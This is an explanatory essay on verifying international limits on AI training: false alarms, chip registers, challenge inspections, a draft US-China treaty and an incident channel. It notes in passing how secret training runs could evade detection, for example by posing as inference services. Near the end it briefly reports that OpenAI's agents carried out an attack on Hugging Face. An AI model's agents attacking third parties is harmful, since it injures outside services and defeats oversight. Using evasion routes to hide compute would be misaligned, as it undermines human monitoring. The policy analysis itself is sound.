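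If a recursion did take months and rivals noticed it early, r would be low and they could check a warning before attacking. But it could be hard to notice, because AI systems doing research may use much of their computing for inference, which could look from outside like a busy service for paying customers. If neither side can tell when the other has crossed a red line, the line is less useful, even if both understand it.

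A second reply is that the size of the gap between rivals matters more than how advanced their systems are. If both sides were confident that the gap would stay small, neither would have much reason to attack. The commenter also suggests that stealing a rival's model could be a form of MAIM, because it would narrow the gap. Theft would usually be less provocative than destruction, so F would be lower and a state could act on weaker evidence. But theft would not remove the danger of losing control, and it would leave two governments with the model instead of one.

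The commenter also wants states to keep their AI projects vulnerable to one another, for example by concentrating chips in a few unfortified places. This could reduce the escalation, since a state that knows it can stop a rival's project next month has less reason to do so today. However, Wildeford points out that a state might prefer to threaten massive retaliation, protect its data centres and make its progress hard to judge. If one side did this, the other would have less time and worse evidence.

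### False alarms, and warnings that stop a project

False alarms can also make inspectors less thorough when they respond to later ones. If inspectors restarted the better test every morning at all 1,000 sites, they could expect about one false alarm a day, or 365 a year. They might investigate the first few thoroughly but eventually just telephone the site manager. The meter would still detect 87 per cent of hidden runs, but if inspectors properly followed up only half its alarms, they would find about 43 per cent.

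A test can be working properly and still produce many false alarms. With the less precise test, about ten of every eleven alarms would be false, so ten fruitless inspections in a row would not be surprising. If each site independently has a one-in-1,000 chance of being in violation, the eleventh alarm is still 9 per cent likely to be real. If the inspectors somehow knew that exactly one of the 1,000 sites was in violation, clearing the first ten would raise the chance for the eleventh to 71 per cent, so tired inspectors might give up just when an alarm was most likely to be real.

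Israel's experience in 1973 shows how hard it is to learn the right lesson from a false alarm. That spring, after warnings that Egypt would attack in May, Israel put its forces on alert at considerable expense, but no attack came. In October, Egypt massed troops under cover of an exercise, and Israeli military intelligence still thought war unlikely the day before Egypt and Syria attacked. The false alarm was only one of several reasons for the mistake, but it had strengthened the position of the analysts who expected no war.

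The May warning about Egypt may not have been a false alarm. Historians disagree about whether Egypt had planned to attack that month and postponed it, or was only bluffing. A correct warning can look false if the people it was about change their plans.

A warning that stops an AI project could often look like a false alarm afterwards. Suppose a government learns of a secret training run and confronts the state responsible, which quietly stops the run and deletes the model. Inspectors would then find ordinary servers answering customers' questions, and the informant would appear to have lied.

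Such cases would distort an intelligence service's record. If a service issues ten warnings and is right about five, but four of those five projects stop before anyone can confirm them, its record will show one success in ten. A government that relied on this record would give the next warning a 10 per cent chance of being right. At the assumed costs, that is too low to justify ordering a suspension of work, though the true rate of 50 per cent would be more than enough.

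An intelligence service could also abuse this explanation by claiming that every empty building had housed a project whose operators it had frightened into stopping. No inspection could then prove the service wrong. Analysts in the Iraq case did something similar when they treated evidence against their theory about the aluminium tubes as support for it.

The value of a warning also depends on whether the project then stopped or moved, which investigators can't tell from an empty building. If it stopped, the warning achieved what sabotage would have, at much less risk. If it moved, its leaders now know that someone is watching, and the investigators may have lost the only site they knew about.

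## How can rules make uncertain warnings usable?

A government can act on an uncertain warning if its first response does little harm and is easy to reverse. Weak evidence can justify asking a question even when it could not justify sabotage. A good first response also produces better evidence. The answer may justify an inspection, and the inspectors' findings may justify switching off the chips.

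Governments can question each other without a treaty, but they don't have to answer. Rules can set a deadline for answering and make failure to answer a violation.

### One suspicious building

Suppose the United States and China have joined the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted. American analysts notice a building in a Chinese industrial park with cooling towers and a steady power draw of 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100-equivalents. The building is missing from the treaty's register of AI data centres, but it could be a cryptocurrency mine.

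To make a private query, the Americans need to show only that the building calls for an explanation. They would tell the Chinese government what they had noticed, and inform the treaty's Executive Council and the head of its technical body. China would have to acknowledge the question within 36 hours and answer it within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days, and Scher and colleagues think that even five may be too long for AI. A mistaken question wastes a little of the officials' time. But a question also warns the people running a real project, so the Americans might first arrange to watch the gates, because 10,000 chips in 1,250 eight-chip servers would be hard to drive away unnoticed.

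**Explanation.** Suppose China replies that the building is a cryptocurrency mine. It has to explain the cooling towers and the power use, and provide something the Americans can check, such as invoices for mining machines. If the documents are genuine, the matter can end there. If the supplier has never heard of the customer, the case for an inspection is much stronger. American analysts treated Iraq's true explanation of its aluminium tubes as a cover story, so it would help if the two sides agreed in advance which records would settle a question.

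An inspection requires credible information about dangerous AI activity, and a false explanation might help supply it. If the Executive Council approves the inspection, China has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Meanwhile, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The inspectors' main task is to count the chips. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents should be on the register, whatever it is computing.

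Suppose inspectors count 9,000 AI chips, and the owner says they were running a translation service. Checking this could take weeks. Under the draft treaty, chips must stay switched off whenever the technical body cannot get enough assurance about their use. Unresolved doubt is therefore enough to keep the chips off, without proof of a forbidden training run. An innocent owner would lose income but could restart the chips later, and a regime could pay compensation.

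**Sanction.** The Council must now establish that a violation occurred and what part the government played in it. The unregistered cluster is a violation in itself, but officials may have run it, ignored it or known nothing about it. The Council could require extra monitoring, make China give up the chips, call for sanctions or recommend force.

The answer and the inspection could together take six days, plus however long the Council deliberates. In six days, about 2,000 H100s running at their rated speed could perform 10^24 FLOP, the treaty's limit for a training run. A state can save most of that time by asking for an inspection without sending a query first. The treaty's low limit also leaves some room for delay. Daley (2026) warns in *Proving the Negative* that a regime provides "information, not a warning" if it detects a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model.

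### What a register changes

A traveller who enters the European Union with €10,000 or more in cash has to declare it. If the traveller doesn't, customs officers can detain the money without first proving that it came from crime.

The draft treaty would apply a similar rule to AI chips. Within 120 days, each government would have to register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, listing its location, the type and number of chips, and their serial numbers where available. It would have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working ones until the technical body certified their destruction, so a government could not explain missing chips by claiming to have scrapped them.

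With the register, an accuser has to prove only that a cluster exists and is not on the list, but the register does not help to find the cluster. In a post about cheating, MIRI guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring.

A duty to admit inspectors shifts the burden of proof further. In Britain, a driver who refuses a breath test without a reasonable excuse commits an offence, and the police do not have to prove that the driver was drunk. A treaty can likewise make it a violation to keep inspectors out of a site, whether or not there is a forbidden project there.

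The IAEA used this approach with North Korea. In 1992 its measurements did not match the amount of plutonium North Korea said it had produced. In February 1993 the agency asked to inspect two undeclared sites, and North Korea refused. On 1 April the agency's board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement and referred the case to the United Nations Security Council. The board did not have to prove how much plutonium North Korea had hidden.

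Proof of the breach did not stop the programme. North Korea had already announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In May the Security Council asked it to reconsider but imposed no sanctions. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

### If an innocent government refuses

The building in the industrial park might belong to a Chinese military intelligence agency that has no forbidden project but does not want American inspectors near its computers. If China turned the inspectors away, it would break its duty to admit them, but the refusal would be much weaker evidence of secret training.

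The more often innocent governments refuse inspection, the weaker a refusal is as evidence of a real project. Suppose that half of 100 suspicious sites have real projects, and that governments hiding one refuse inspection 90 per cent of the time. That gives 45 refusals. If innocent governments refuse 30 per cent of the time, they add another 15, so a refusal means a 75 per cent chance of a real project. If they refuse only 5 per cent of the time, the chance rises to about 95 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show why a regime should make it easy for innocent governments to accept inspection.

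The Chemical Weapons Convention does this through managed access. A government may cover equipment, put away papers and switch off computer screens, or let inspectors choose a few rooms at random. If it holds anything back, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern another way. The draft AI treaty would similarly allow more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive sites. In the intelligence agency's building, inspectors might check the cables between the chips without seeing any data. Scher and colleagues note that training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections than inference does, so finding slow cables would give some reassurance.

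If a government still refuses to admit inspectors, the penalty should be proportionate to that refusal. Other countries could stop selling it chips until it lets the inspectors in, and resume sales the next day if the inspectors find nothing. Attacking the building would still require evidence of what was inside.

MIRI expects world leaders who fear extinction to go much further. They would threaten to destroy a country's means of developing dangerous AI unless it could prove, to their satisfaction, that it was not doing so. MIRI calls this "verification at gunpoint". Putting the burden of proof on the accused country seems dangerous, because the accuser could keep asking for more. In 2003, Iraq could not convince its accusers that it had destroyed its weapons. An innocent country would be safer if the treaty listed what it had to show and barred the accuser from adding to the list during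 a crisis.

### Why has nobody demanded a chemical weapons inspection?

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state. The accused government has no right to refuse. Scher notes that nobody has ever used this power.

The rules are fairly strong. The accused government may get only 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach the country. The convention's governing council can stop an inspection it considers abusive only if three quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. But once the inspectors arrive, the government has up to 108 hours to let them inside the site.

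There is no official explanation for the disuse of challenge inspections, but several reasons are plausible. A government might clean up a small laboratory in 108 hours, and a failed inspection would embarrass the accuser and help the suspect. A request might also reveal an intelligence source, and the accused government could respond by demanding an inspection of the accuser's own chemical plants. Governments can also use quieter methods, including private questions and special missions like the one that investigated reports of chemical attacks in Syria from 2014. Each year without a challenge inspection also makes the first one look like a graver accusation.

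It is also possible that the threat of inspection has deterred violations. We cannot tell from the absence of inspections whether the power works so well that nobody needs to use it or whether governments are afraid to use it.

Routine use of challenge inspections would make each request less of an accusation. The draft AI treaty would allow up to 20 a year in each country, and negotiators could reserve some of them for sites chosen at random. Rivals have inspected each other frequently before. American and Russian inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years after the START treaty on nuclear weapons came into force in 1994.

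### How soon and how surely?

The IAEA decides in advance how quickly it should notice if a government diverts nuclear material from a declared site. The 2001 edition of its *Safeguards Glossary* bases this time limit on how long the government would need to turn the material into parts for a bomb.

| Material | Time needed to make bomb parts | Agency's goal for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
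| Spent reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

The goals are a compromise, because a government with plutonium metal could finish the parts weeks before the agency's deadline. They apply to quantities that might be enough for a bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. When planning inspections, the agency has typically aimed for a 90 per cent chance of detection where it wants high assurance, and accepted a lower chance elsewhere. It usually sets the chance of a false alarm in its material accounts at 5 per cent or less, so that it has fewer false discrepancies to investigate.

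An AI treaty could set similar goals based on how long a cluster would take to exceed its training limit. Running at their rated speed, 16 H100s would take about two years to perform 10^24 FLOP. The same computation would take 100 chips about four months, 1,000 chips 12 days, and 10,000 chips 28 hours. A monthly check might therefore be enough for a cluster of 100 chips but not for one of 1,000, and the largest sites would need continuous monitoring.

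A false-alarm rate of 5 per cent can be acceptable if an alarm leads only to another check. In the earlier example of 1,000 sites with one violation, a test that caught 90 per cent of violations, with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, would produce about 50 false alarms, and each alarm would have less than a 2 per cent chance of being real. At the costs assumed there, that chance is still high enough to justify an inspection.

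The IAEA's detection goals apply to nuclear material that governments have declared. Meeting those goals would not have revealed Iraq's secret programme before 1991, and inspectors could not use similar goals for AI to measure how often they missed an undeclared cluster.

The choice of goals is also political. Daley describes how the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year in 1963 as part of a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. Inspectors were needed because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. He argues that each number reflected how much uncertainty a government was willing to accept, and that neither followed from the science. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests. An agreed goal would at least make it harder for opponents of an AI treaty to raise the standard whenever detection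 improved.

### Who judges the evidence?

The draft treaty has a serious weakness because its shift in the burden of proof would fail for the United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced AI. They would initially be the only members of its Executive Council, which could order an inspection only if both agreed. China could therefore vote against inspecting the building in its own industrial park. This would not clearly be a refusal to admit inspectors, because the duty to admit them begins only after the Council orders an inspection.

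Negotiators could fix this by adopting the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule that an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it. On a council of two, both countries would have to vote against an inspection to stop it.

The treaty would still have an advantage over MAIM, which has no neutral fact-finder.

| | Draft treaty | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Must a suspected state answer questions? | Yes, within five days | No |
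| Who checks the site? | Inspectors approved by both sides | The rival's intelligence services |
| Who decides whether there is a violation? | The United States and China together | Each threatened state for itself |
| What comes before force? | Sanctions and other pressure, except in an emergency | No fixed sequence |
| Who reviews an attack afterwards? | The Executive Council | Nobody |

Under MAIM, an innocent state has no agreed way to clear itself. It could invite its rival to visit, but the rival would not have to come or accept what it saw. States could add inspections and deadlines to MAIM, but the arrangement would then need much of the cooperation it was supposed to do without.

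The draft treaty still leaves a danger that a state will act alone. A member with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could use cyber attacks or military force without the Council's approval. It would have to state publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop. Other members would promise in advance not to retaliate against a measured attack, but a nuclear-armed country seems very unlikely to keep that promise after a rival had bombed one of its data centres by mistake. The Council would review the attack, but the attacker could block a finding against itself if it sat on the Council.

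Separating fact-finding from decisions about how to respond would help. Inspectors could report how many chips they counted and whether those chips were on the register, and leave the response to governments. The simpler the fact, the less it matters who the inspectors are. Inspectors who distrust each other can agree that a room contains 9,000 chips, but may never agree whether its owner was trying to build superintelligence.

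### When inspection becomes spying

Even a chip count reveals how much computing power a country has. Daley points out that closer monitoring could show how quickly a country can mobilise that power, where its bottlenecks are and how its best laboratories work. Analysts could also store the data and learn more from it later with better AI.

He expects this to create a vicious circle. A government that fears spying gives inspectors less access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Its rival then demands more access, which makes the government fear spying even more. Better monitoring technology can make agreement harder if it also enables better spying.

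The fear has a basis in experience. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications. Even a government with no forbidden weapons would have had reason to object.

To limit the problem, Daley wants monitoring equipment that reveals little beyond whether a country is complying, and that lets the country check what has been recorded. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* suggests neutral data centres that rival states would build and guard together. It also discusses building verification into the chips, but reports that experts disagree about whether this is possible. Some think production at scale would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while others think it can't be done. Countries that made a treaty depend on such chips could therefore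 end up waiting for technology that never works. Managed access would reveal more, but inspectors could start using it much sooner.

### The US-China channel

The United States and China have begun to set up a way to warn each other about AI accidents. On 25 September 2026, the White House announced a channel for AI incidents and a separate dialogue on risks and benefits, with another exchange due by November. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese government confirmed both the next day.

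In mid-November the American and Chinese governments were still developing a direct channel for reporting AI incidents. Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026) quotes the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that each country would use it to notify the other quickly of serious incidents involving its own models. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described the channel on 12 November as a proposal. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked what would count as an incident and who would be at each end of the channel.

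Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

As Bessent described it, the channel would not help much with the suspicious building. Each government would report problems with its own models, and a government hiding a project would have good reason not to. To use the channel for questions about each other's projects, the two governments would have to agree on a deadline for replies and on what a reply must contain. They could begin with confidential questions about particular buildings, without agreeing on any limits for AI development.

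In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow to exchange notifications, such as warnings of missile launches. The centres later also carried messages required by arms control treaties, including notices of inspections. An AI channel could grow in a similar way, but neither side could rely on the other's answers without inspections to check them.

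The officials at each end would also need information from companies. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. China's government has more power over its companies, but several agencies share responsibility for AI. If Chinese officials had asked American officials about the attack on Hugging Face on 17 July, the Americans might have had no answer, because OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible.

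IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the dialogue to discuss which verification technologies the two countries might use, and whether they or a third party should do the auditing. These talks could begin before there is a treaty to verify. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future, so the two governments may have to rely on questions that neither is obliged to answer.
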